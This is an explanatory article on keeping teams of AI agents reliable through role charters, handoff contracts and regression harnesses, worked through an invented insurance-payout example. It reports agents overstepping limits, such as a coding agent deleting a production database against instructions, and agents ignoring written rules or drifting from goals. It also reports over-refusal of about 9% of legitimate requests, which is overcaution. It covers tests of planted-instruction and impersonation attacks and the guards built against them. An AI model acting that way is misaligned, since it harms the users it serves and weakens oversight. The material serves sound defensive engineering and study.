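# Role charters, handoff contracts and regression harnesses for teams of AI agents

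## What charters, handoff contracts and regression harnesses are

Role charters, handoff contracts and regression harnesses are tools for keeping a team of AI agents reliable when the agents pass work to one another. A role charter is a written statement of one agent's purpose and what it may and may not do. A handoff contract sets out what an agent must deliver to the next one and what happens when the delivery falls short. A regression harness is test software that reruns a fixed set of inputs after every change to the system and compares the results with stored ones. Because the tools are used at different times, an error missed with one may still be found with another.

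### Agents, workflows and handoffs

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act on something and read what happened. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query, a web search or an instruction to a bank. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. They do not count a system without the loop as an agent.

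A multi-agent workflow divides one task among several agents, each with its own role and context. An agent's context is the instructions, documents and earlier results available to the model as it works. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" more narrowly, for systems in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps, and "agent" for a model that directs its own process. The wider sense is more useful for questions of reliability, because work can go wrong as it passes between two agents whether code or another model chose the next agent.

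A handoff is the transfer of work, with its data and requirements, from one agent (upstream) to another (downstream). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines it more narrowly, as a one-way transfer in which the upstream agent calls a handoff function and the downstream agent starts at once with the latest state of the conversation. The guide contrasts this with a manager pattern, in which a central agent calls the others as tools and keeps control throughout. The choice of pattern affects which agent talks to the customer, but it matters less for reliability, because in both patterns a requirement can be lost when it is passed from one context to another.

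OpenAI advises getting as much as possible out of a single agent before dividing the work among several. Its guide recommends splitting when a prompt has filled up with if-then branches, or when the agent keeps choosing wrongly among similar tools. The number of tools is a poor indicator of when to split, because some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than ten that overlap.

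Anthropic's main reason for using a team is capacity, since several agents can search in parallel, each with its own context. On the company's internal research test, a team of 2025 models, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 agents, outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. But Anthropic reports that single agents used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so part of the team's advantage may come from more computation rather than teamwork.

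*Multi-Agent Governance*, a chapter of an online book on specifying agents, says that an agent's work has to be checked by a separate agent, which is a reason to use multiple agents that is unrelated to capacity. The chapter otherwise discourages multi-agent designs and recommends a single agent where the task fits comfortably in one context.

Dividing the work also creates new ways for it to fail. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave the others short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, the engineers had the lead agent give each of the others most of what a role charter contains: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

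### An invented insurance claim

A hypothetical insurer runs three agents. The intake agent reads the customer's claim form and policy and turns them into a structured record. The assessment agent works out what the insurer owes. The payment agent sends the money.

A customer claims EUR 1,200. The policy has a deductible of EUR 200, the part of the loss that the customer bears, and reimburses 80% of the rest. The correct payout is

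(1,200 − 200) × 0.8 = EUR 800.

Suppose the assessment agent applies the percentage first and subtracts the deductible afterwards:

1,200 × 0.8 − 200 = EUR 760.

The wrong payout is a positive number in the right currency, below the sum claimed and close to what anyone would expect, so nothing in the figure itself would alert the payment agent. For a claim *A*, a deductible *D* and a reimbursement rate *r*, the correct payout is (*A* − *D*)*r* and the wrong one is *Ar* − *D*. The wrong payout is too low by *D*(1 − *r*), whatever the size of the claim. Under this policy, every customer whose claim is large enough for a payout under both formulas loses EUR 40. On a policy with no deductible, or with full reimbursement, the two formulas give the same result, so the payout does not reveal the mistake.

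The set-up is simple but realistic. OpenAI's guide names home insurance claims as a suitable job for agents because it depends on reading free-form documents. Reid and colleagues use an internal claims pipeline as their example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent. Among the firms they consulted in 2026 that chained agents into stages, work usually moved in discrete handoffs, often with only one agent active at a time.

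### What each tool does

The owner of the system writes a role charter before any run. It states the agent's purpose, its permitted and forbidden actions, its inputs and outputs, and the limits of its authority. The assessment agent's charter might require it to compute payouts from the intake record and subtract the deductible before applying the percentage, and forbid it to order a payment or alter the sum claimed. The agent reads the charter as part of its prompt, and enforcement software may read it too. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for guarding multi-agent systems, includes an "Agent Charter" that describes only behaviour at the observable boundaries of the system. Outside software can therefore check whether an agent follows its charter without knowing the agent's reasoning, for example by detecting that the assessment agent sent a message to the bank. Limiting the charter to observable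 behaviour also lets several agents with the same role share one.

A handoff contract applies during the run, when work passes from one agent to the next. The people responsible for the two agents should write it together. *Multi-Agent Governance* calls it a "seam contract" and gives it four parts: the schema of the message (its fields and their types), what the receiver may assume, what the receiver must check, and what happens when the input breaks the contract. The check covers the message and, in a better contract, the data behind it. If the contract between assessment and payment requires only a positive amount in euros no larger than the claim, EUR 760 passes. A contract that also recomputes the payout from the intake record rejects EUR 760, and must also specify whether the claim goes back to the assessment agent, stops, or goes to a person.

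Engineers write the regression harness, which runs after somebody has changed the system and before the new version handles real claims. It compares the new version's outputs and action logs on a fixed set of inputs with a stored baseline. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes tests of new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests of existing ones, which should pass nearly every time. A drop in the regression score means that something has broken. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a post on Google's developer blog, says the main point of such a suite is confidence that a new prompt, tool definition or model did not make the agent worse overall.

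If the insurer replaces the model behind its assessment agent and the stored claim now comes out at EUR 760, the harness shows the change before it affects a customer. But the harness can only compare new answers with stored ones. If the engineers recorded the baseline while the agent was already making the mistake, the stored answer is EUR 760, and a later repair will show up as a failure. If every stored claim has no deductible, the harness will pass both the correct formula and the wrong one.

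### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A developer can implement any rule in a charter through the agent's prompt or through the software around the agent. For example, the developer can put "never order a payment" in the assessment agent's prompt and rely on the model to comply. Alternatively, the developer can withhold the payment tool from that agent, or have a program reject its requests before they reach the bank. The same rule then holds even if the model tries to order a payment.

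Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the prompt-only version "Pretty Please" enforcement, and attributes to it an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, also acknowledges that the model usually follows a "never do this" instruction but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file contains text planted to mislead it. For anything that must not happen, the guide recommends permissions and hooks. A hook is a command that the surrounding software runs at a set point, such as before every tool call, and it can block the call. Some hooks have a model make the decision, so the check is certain to run but the result still depends on a model's judgement.

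Prompt rules fail at very different rates depending on the rule and the setting. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, with a range of 25% to 85% across models. The models often could not see the facts they needed to apply the rule, so disobedience explains only part of the result. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its prompt, still made violating calls in 13–15% of episodes designed to provoke them, compared with more than 98% without the policy. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

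More limited evidence from ordinary coding work also suggests that agents often don't follow written instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared code changes by three coding agents with the projects' written instructions and found mean compliance of 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. The median instruction was tested against only three changes. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance tended to fall as an agent wrote more code within a session, even for a deliberately trivial instruction.

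*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. The agents partly complied with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but none of them complied with rules that told them to refuse the task or hand it off. This is the result most relevant to charters, which consist largely of such rules of restraint. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, which explains some of the noncompliance, but they never followed the hand-off rule even when the researchers reminded them of it or quoted it to them.

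In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), coding agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in only 5 of 90 steps, and a gate in code blocked all five attempts.

A gate of this kind is a small program that checks a proposed action before it happens. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current database state, and returns "allow" or "reject". They tested four gates on simulated airline customer service, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The EUR 760 payout would be a silent failure. The gates raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with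 fresh runs gave nearly the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that the researchers did not repeat.

Almost all of the gain on the older model came from one gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. But a rule enforced in code can still be a bad rule. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so nearly everything it stopped was a false alarm.

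Code can also enforce a rule only if the available data show whether the rule was followed. It can check whether an agent subtracted the deductible first, but not whether the agent treated a bereaved claimant with tact. Baracaldo accepts that model-based enforcement is currently the best option for loosely defined aims, such as preventing flattery. Many rules fall between these extremes, and some can move from prompt to code. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract constraints from an instruction file and turns them into Python checks, which intercept the agent's commands and file changes. Someone still has to confirm that the checks match the intent of the instructions.

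### Two meanings of "harness"

The word "harness" has two meanings in this field, and Mullen and Gunderman use both in the same post. An agent harness is the software that runs an agent. It turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Hooks and similar controls operate in this software. An evaluation harness is the software that tests an agent by supplying tasks, recording the steps and grading the results. A regression harness is an evaluation harness that compares a new version with an old one.

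Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and its agent harness together. An update to the agent harness could therefore change the insurer's payouts even if its model and prompts stayed the same. Such an update is as good a reason to run the regression harness as a new model is.

### Where the tools come from

All three have precedents in software engineering. Well before language models, engineers of multi-agent software gave each program a role with duties and permissions, and role charters continue that practice. Handoff contracts draw on design by contract, a method in which programmers specify what must be true before a software component runs and what will be true afterwards. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents by listing the required inputs and outputs for each role. Regression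 testing is also routine in software. Programmers rerun old tests after each change to check whether anything has stopped working. Unlike most of the software they test this way, a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

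## How agents drift and how their errors spread and mix

The EUR 760 payout starts with one agent misapplying one rule. Many failures in agent teams are harder to trace, because the problem often appears in a different agent from the one that caused it. Researchers have catalogued these failures by reading agent teams' logs.

### The MAST catalogue

Much of this research builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). To create it, six experts read about 150 traces (full logs of runs) from five open-source systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts noted what went wrong without a fixed list of failures, compared their notes, and continued until new traces stopped producing new kinds of failure. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories.

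The first definitions were too vague. When three annotators independently labelled the same five traces, their agreement was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team rewrote the definitions, the annotators reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five traces, an average of 0.88. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to build the taxonomy.

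The researchers then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label more traces. When it was given the definitions and worked examples, its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures they had marked. The latest version of the dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, far more than the experts read, so its percentages depend mostly on a model's labels.

| Category | Typical failures | Share in the earlier version (about 200 traces) | Share in the latest version (1,642 traces) |
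|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps, ignoring a requirement, not recognising that the task is finished | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, guessing instead of asking, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all | 21.3% | 23.5% |

Each percentage is a share of the failures found in one collection of traces. The larger collection has a different mix of systems, tasks and models, so the shares changed even though the 14 modes stayed the same. The order of the categories also stayed the same, and it is safer to rely on than the exact figures.

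Some later papers still use the old figures. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) attribute 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the model. That number is the sum of the first two categories in the earlier version, which is now about 77%. Their attribution is also doubtful, because those categories include ignored instructions, which Cemri and colleagues say can come from a weak model as well as a bad design. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also describe failure rates of 41% to 87% as "in production", although Cemri and colleagues measured them on benchmarks.

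There is better evidence that design matters. Cemri and colleagues kept the same model but added a step to ChatDev, a simulated software company, to check the program against the overall aim of the task. The success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points, and clearer role descriptions also helped. Before the change, a chess program that accepted illegal moves had passed every review because the reviewing agent checked only things like whether the code compiled.

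### Drift within a run, between agents and between versions

An agent drifts within a run when it gradually stops pursuing the goal or keeping to the role it started with. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language-model agents gave them competing goals, or had them pursue another goal as a means to an end, and compared their behaviour with a neutral baseline, in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the models drifted more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when the researchers pressured them to change course. This seems to be partly because agents become more likely to continue patterns in their context as it grows.

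Newer models resist this better, but they can pick up drift from other agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and told them to maximise profit. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure, but when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often drifted too. Any handoff that passes on the whole conversation, as OpenAI's handoff function does, carries this risk. A handoff that passes only a structured record would leave out most of that history.

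Requirements can also drift between agents even when every agent keeps its goal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, and identified 20 failure modes. In one, which they call scope distortion, an agent delegating a task drops, narrows or widens a limit such as a price ceiling or an approval step, and the agent that receives the task then does something nobody authorised.

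Suppose the insurer's intake agent records the policy terms as "deductible EUR 200, reimbursement 80%". Both numbers are right, but the record does not show which to apply first. The assessment agent has to guess, and a wrong guess produces a payout of EUR 760.

Drift between versions happens when somebody changes a model, a prompt, a tool or the team itself. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT with the same roles on two models that are now old, and GPT-4o produced substantially fewer design and misalignment failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that adding agents to a team frequently disrupted task routing that had worked before.

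A check can also become outdated when business rules change, even if the agents stay the same. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) simulated 200 purchasing projects whose approval rules changed partway through. In 40,000 checks, a validator that kept the old rules accepted invalid purchases 3,961 times. A validator with the new rules and only the old data fields accepted no invalid purchases but blocked valid ones 2,618 times because its data did not include the new approvals. An insurer that changes its policy terms may therefore have to change both the rule in a handoff contract and the fields that the upstream agent delivers.

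### How one error spreads

The simplest model of a chain assumes that each agent gets its step right with probability *p*, that their errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the result. With *n* agents, the reliability of the chain is

*R* = *p*ⁿ.

Ten agents that are each right 95% of the time give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The insurer's three agents would give about 0.86.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same assumptions to agents working in parallel and compares the team with a single agent. The team's failure rate divided by the single agent's is (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*), which is about 8 for the ten agents and cannot exceed *n*. The paper also considers a central agent that detects a share *d* of the errors. If the team corrects every error it detects, each agent's effective error rate falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *d* at 80%, that rate is 1%, so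 under these assumptions an imperfect check at each handoff raises the ten-agent team's reliability from 0.60 to about 0.90.

Real agents' errors are not independent, however, especially if the agents run on the same model. If all ten agents failed on the same 5% of cases, the chain would succeed 95% of the time, not 60%. The same overlap makes agents worse at checking each other. Two independent agents would both get a case wrong 0.25% of the time (0.05²), but two agents that fail on the same cases would do so 5% of the time. So assuming independence can underestimate how often a chain succeeds, as *p*ⁿ does here, and overestimate how reliable a second agent's review is.

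*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such blind spots in debates, where several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Among 3,211 failed debates, teams built on one model had more trouble recovering from errors than teams that mixed models. One error also made others more likely. Agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of comparable debates.

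A debate between agents can succeed despite errors. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, while failures to recover appeared in 37% of the successful ones and 94% of the failed ones. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The study used open-weight models, and a debate gives agents more chances to correct one another than a one-way chain does.

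In a chain of agents, recovering from an error depends on an agent rechecking the work it receives. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes reran calculations. On that evidence, the insurer's payment agent might recompute a payout but would be unlikely to reopen the claim form to see whether the intake agent had read it correctly.

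*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error as an infection that passes along the connections between agents. In its simplified form, the number of affected agents grows at first if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*,

where *β* is the rate at which an error crosses a connection, *δ* is the rate at which agents recover, and *ρ*(*A*) measures how densely the team is connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections). If all five members of a team talk to one another, *ρ*(*A*) is 4, so they would have to recover at least four times as fast as the error spreads. In a strict one-way chain it is 0. An error can still travel to the last agent, but it cannot circulate and grow.

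### Error amplification by team structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same total token budget.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
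| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus some direct messages between the others | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Decentralised | All the agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Independent | No communication; a final step joins the outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work came from coordination failures. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. In the paper, the factor for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Google Research's own summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, makes the misreading easy because it describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's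 mistake reaches the final result.

The amplification figures are also poor predictors of team performance. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. The task mattered much more. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

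Still, the study gives some reason to have somebody compare the agents' work. The rate at which agents failed to use information established earlier was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. More communication was not always better, since misunderstandings and conflicts between agents were more common in hybrid teams (12.4%) than in centralised ones (1.8%).

*From Spark to Fire* seems to show the opposite, because errors quickly saturated teams organised around a hub. The two findings are probably compatible. A lead agent that cross-checks the others' work can stop their errors, but an error it accepts can reach every agent.

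### When errors mix

Interleaved errors can be defined as errors from several agents or parallel branches that mix in shared work, so that their sources are hard to separate. Researchers have not yet settled on a definition.

Suppose the intake agent misreads the customer's claim as EUR 1,250 instead of EUR 1,200, and the assessment agent subtracts the deductible last:

1,250 × 0.8 − 200 = EUR 800.

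This is the correct payout, so a check of the final figure finds no error. If the engineers repair only the assessment agent, the payout becomes (1,250 − 200) × 0.8 = EUR 840. If they repair only the intake agent, it becomes EUR 760. Either repair alone makes the payout wrong, and a regression harness that stores only final payouts would flag the repair as the fault.

Errors can be hard to separate even when they don't cancel out. Cemri and colleagues point out that a missing piece of information looks much the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system cut it from an overlong context. Shekkizhar and colleagues found final records that no longer showed which instruction had authorised an action. To trace such errors, engineers need a log of what each agent received and delivered.

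### When every agent is right

A team can also fail without any agent making a mistake. Suppose a policy pays at most EUR 1,000 a year, and a customer makes two claims that are each worth EUR 800. Two payment agents handle them at the same time:

1. The first agent reads that EUR 1,000 is left.
2. The second agent reads the same figure.
3. The first agent pays EUR 800 and records that EUR 200 is left.
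4. The second agent, still relying on the old figure, pays EUR 800 and also records that EUR 200 is left.

Each payment is correct for its claim and within the limit the agent saw. Together they exceed the limit by EUR 600, but the record still shows money left. Heng calls this a failure of global coherence and gives a similar example, in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each validly spends 6.

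In the usual remedy, which comes from databases, each agent records which version of the balance it read, and the software blocks the payment if the balance has changed since. Heng tested this on simulated telecom customer service by changing a fact after the agent had read it. The agent acted on the outdated fact in all ten runs with ordinary policy checks and in none with version checks.

Showing agents the current count does not reliably keep them within a shared limit. In another test, a team limited to 20 commands in total exceeded the limit in all five runs without a live count and in four of five with one. No run went over when the software refused the 21st command or gave each role a fixed quota. A team-wide limit therefore has to belong to someone or something that can enforce it.

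Heng also proves that an agent with missing information can be sure of acting correctly only if the same action is right in every situation that fits what it sees. If *k* such situations each need a different action, no strategy can guarantee success more often than 1 in *k*. In 40 tasks with three possible answers, GPT-6 Sol solved all 40 when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, and longer reasoning, a second agent or majority voting gave no significant improvement over guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. If the intake record omits the deductible, a better assessment agent will not fix the problem unless it can look the deductible up.

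Checks between pairs of agents can all pass even when the combined work is inconsistent. Heng had separate agents match the terms used in different databases of concepts, one pair of databases at a time. The merged results contained hidden conflicts in 9 of 40 tasks. Checking each pair found none of these conflicts, while checking the whole network found all nine. The automatic repair also removed some correct matches. Pairwise checks are enough when the agents' shared data form a chain or another structure without loops. The insurer's three agents form a chain, so contracts at the two handoffs can keep a single claim consistent, but they cannot enforce an annual limit that spans several claims.

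These experiments are small, with as few as five runs per condition, and Heng deliberately caused the outdated readings and hid the deciding events. They are good evidence that the remedies work, but they do not show how often agent teams run into these problems.

### Which tool could catch which failure

*Maat* (2026), a system that checks contracts between agents, matches some of the MAST failures to specific checks. For example, a check for required fields can detect withheld information, and a comparison of the same items across handoffs can detect ignored input. The paper calls this conceptual coverage and does not present the failures as solved. A similar matching for the insurer's workflow looks like this:

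| Failure | Example | Tool that could catch it | When the tool would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting outside a role | The assessment agent orders a payment | Role charter, enforced in code | The rule is only in the prompt |
| Goal drift within a run | The intake agent starts to favour speed over accuracy | Role charter for the goal, handoff contract for the results | The careless records still have the right form |
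| Requirement lost between agents | The order of deductible and percentage disappears | Handoff contract that compares the record with the policy | The contract compares it only with the previous message |
| Drift between versions | A new model starts paying EUR 760 | Regression harness | No stored claim has a deductible |
| Error passed downstream | The intake agent misreads the claimed sum | Handoff contract that checks the claim form | The check relies on the intake record |
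| Interleaved errors | Two mistakes produce the correct EUR 800 | Handoff contracts and a harness that check each agent's output | They check only the final payout |
| Outdated shared data | Two valid payments exceed the annual limit | Handoff contract that checks the balance at the moment of payment | It checks each claim separately |
| Nobody responsible for the whole | Each agent leaves a suspicious claim to the others | Role charter that names a responsible agent | That agent cannot see or stop the others' work |

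## Role charters: what they state and how they are enforced

Software must be able to read an agent's charter to enforce it, so the charter needs a fixed format. *MAS-Guard*, which a team at Oracle AI published in October 2026, contains a detailed format.

### The fields of a charter

Each charter has an identifier, an objective, an input contract, an output contract and a list of capabilities. Both contracts have fields for accepted formats, prohibited content and topic policy.

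| Field | What it states | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The agent's role, in ordinary language | A model uses it as background when judging messages |
| Accepted formats | The kinds of data the agent may receive or send, such as plain text, JSON or PDF | Code compares the message's declared format with the list |
| Prohibited content | Categories that must not appear, such as passwords, health data or web addresses | Pattern scanners or classifiers look for them |
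| Topic policy | Subjects that a message may or may not deal with, in ordinary language | A model judges the message |
| Capability scope | Permitted and forbidden abilities, such as running code or using the internet | Code reads signals from the software that runs the agents |

In this schema, "contract" refers to what one agent may receive or send in general, not to a single handoff.

A topic policy can list permitted subjects, prohibited subjects or both, or it can leave subjects unrestricted. A list of permitted subjects blocks messages that nobody foresaw, including harmless ones. A list of prohibited subjects lets through everything the owner forgot to mention.

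The owner picks formats, content categories and capabilities from fixed lists of nine, eleven and seven entries, which makes these choices easy to check. But the lists are general, so rules specific to the business, such as how to calculate a payout, have to go into the objective or the topic policy, where only a model can interpret them. Limits on authority, such as the sum above which a person must approve a payout, have to go there too because the schema has no separate field for them.

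### A charter for the assessment agent

A short charter for the insurer's assessment agent could look like this in a simplified version of the schema:

```yaml
charter_id: assessment_agent_charter
objective:
  title: Assessment agent
  description: >
    Work out what the insurer owes on one claim, using only
    the intake record. Subtract the deductible first, then
    apply the reimbursement percentage. If a figure is
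    missing, ask the intake agent for it.
input_contract:
  accepted_types: [application/json]
  prohibited_content_types: [credential, ai_instruction]
  topic_policy:
    mode: denylist
    prohibited_content_topics:
      - title: Claimed approvals
        description: >
          The record must not say that somebody has
          already approved a payout.
output_contract:
  accepted_types: [application/json]
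  prohibited_content_types: [credential, phi]
  topic_policy:
    mode: denylist
    prohibited_content_topics:
      - title: Payment orders
        description: Do not order or schedule a payment.
      - title: Changes to the claim
        description: Do not alter the sum claimed.
features:
  in_scope: [code_execution]
  out_of_scope: [internet_access, message_broadcast]
```

The category "ai_instruction" covers text that tries to give the model orders, which a dishonest customer might hide in a claim form. The abbreviation "phi" stands for protected health information. The agent may run code because it has to do arithmetic.

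The ban on payment orders is set up here as a prohibited topic, so enforcing it depends on a model recognising a payment order. Withholding the payment tool is still more reliable. The Oracle team also treats tool permissions and access control as protections that a charter does not replace.

### How the software checks one message

A separate file from the charter lists the permitted and blocked communication routes between agents. This file, which configures what the Oracle team calls the Control Plane, also assigns a charter to each running agent and sets the response to each kind of violation.

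Suppose the assessment agent sends the payment agent a JSON message with a payout of EUR 800 and a note: "Customer in hardship, transfer the money today."

1. The software looks up the charters of both agents. If one of them has no charter, the owner's settings determine whether the message is isolated or passes.
2. It checks the route. Blocked routes take precedence over permitted ones, and the owner sets a default for routes on neither list. The route from assessment to payment is permitted.
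3. Code compares the format with the sender's output contract and the receiver's input contract. Both accept JSON.
4. Scanners look for prohibited content, and code checks for forbidden capabilities. They find nothing.
5. A model compares the message with the topic policies and finds that the note amounts to a payment order.
6. The software looks up the response to this violation and applies it.

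Each check can lead to one of four responses. "Allow" lets the message through. "Reflect" gives the agent feedback so it can correct itself. "Confirm" pauses the message until a user approves it, and "block" stops it. If several checks call for different responses, the strictest one applies, so no further model is needed to choose between them. If the insurer has chosen "reflect" for topic violations, the assessment agent can send the payout again without the note. If a scanner had also found health data and the insurer had chosen "block" for that, the software would have stopped the message.

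A message with a payout of EUR 760 and no note would pass every check because it uses a permitted route, has the right format and deals with the right subject. The charter states the correct order of calculation, but none of the checks recalculates the payout.

The owner can run the system in "shadow mode", which records what the system would have done but lets every message through. This is an easy way to find rules that would stop legitimate work. Even in enforcement mode, a message passes if the checks exceed the time limit, which was 45 seconds in the Oracle team's tests. For payments, an insurer would probably want the message blocked if the checks run late.

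Besides the charters, the system has a local guard inside individual agents. It uses a model to look for planted instructions in users' messages and tool results, and for consequential tool calls that don't fit the user's request. The guard needs access to the agent's loop, so it cannot protect an agent that the insurer rents from another company and can reach only through messages. It also does not check whether the figures in a tool call are correct or whether the call follows business rules.

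### What the tests on attacks found

The Oracle team tested the system on six benchmarks with 6,615 attacks and 1,850 ordinary tasks. The attacks included instructions planted in documents, agents under an attacker's control, attempts to extract private data, and material meant to make a model waste computation.

The full system cut the share of successful attacks from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse Glimmer 30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3. The average score on ordinary tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, within the tolerance the team had set. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 50.0% to 48.4%.

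The team repeated the tests on GPT-5.6 Terra with some of the protections switched off to find out which ones mattered. The first column of figures below gives the published totals. The other two give averages calculated from the published result for each benchmark, weighted by its number of attacks.

| Protection | Successful attacks, all six benchmarks | Four multi-agent benchmarks | Two single-agent benchmarks |
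|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Route and charter checks in code | 26.4% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
| The same, plus topic checks by a model | 22.0% | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| Local guard only | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Everything | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

More than half of the attacks were on single agents, which largely explains why charters look almost useless in the totals compared with the local guard. One single-agent benchmark, OverThink, supplied 35% of all attacks, and the team gave its agent a charter without any topic or capability rules, so the charter checks had nothing to enforce there.

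In the multi-agent benchmarks, the charter and route checks prevented more attacks than the local guard, and adding the local guard to them made almost no difference. In one case, an attacker posing as a director turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local guard and the checks in code let it through because the agent was allowed to look up records. The topic check blocked it because the sender lacked the authority it claimed.

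Almost all of the charters' benefit came from the model that reads the topic policies. The code checks on routes, formats and capabilities stopped few of the attacks, because most used permitted routes and valid formats. Code is still the better choice for the rules it can express. In one case, it blocked a message that would have redirected an agent to an outside address, because the charter prohibited web addresses.

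The results probably overstate how well the charters work. The AI coding agent that wrote them had each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, which showed what kinds of attack to expect, although it did not see the test cases. For AgentLeak, a benchmark about private data, a program filled in the permitted and forbidden data for every case. An insurer would rarely have such precise information in advance. The benchmarks measure resistance to attackers, so they can't be used to estimate how many honest mistakes a charter would prevent.

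### Better role descriptions

Many charters are only text in a prompt, with no software to enforce them. Cemri and colleagues, who compiled the MAST catalogue of failures, tested how much improving the text helps by rewriting the prompts of two agent teams without changing the models.

In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the product chief had ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. New prompts set out each agent's duties and whom it reported to, gave the chief executive the authority to end conversations, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. On 32 programming jobs, such as writing a chess game, the number of successes rose from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3%.

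The other team used AG2, a framework for building agents, to solve 200 mathematics problems, and the researchers ran each version six times. A better prompt raised the average score from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o. This result is more reliable, but it is weaker evidence about roles because the new prompt also told the agents to verify their answers and specified what to return if a problem lacked data. Either instruction could account for the gain.

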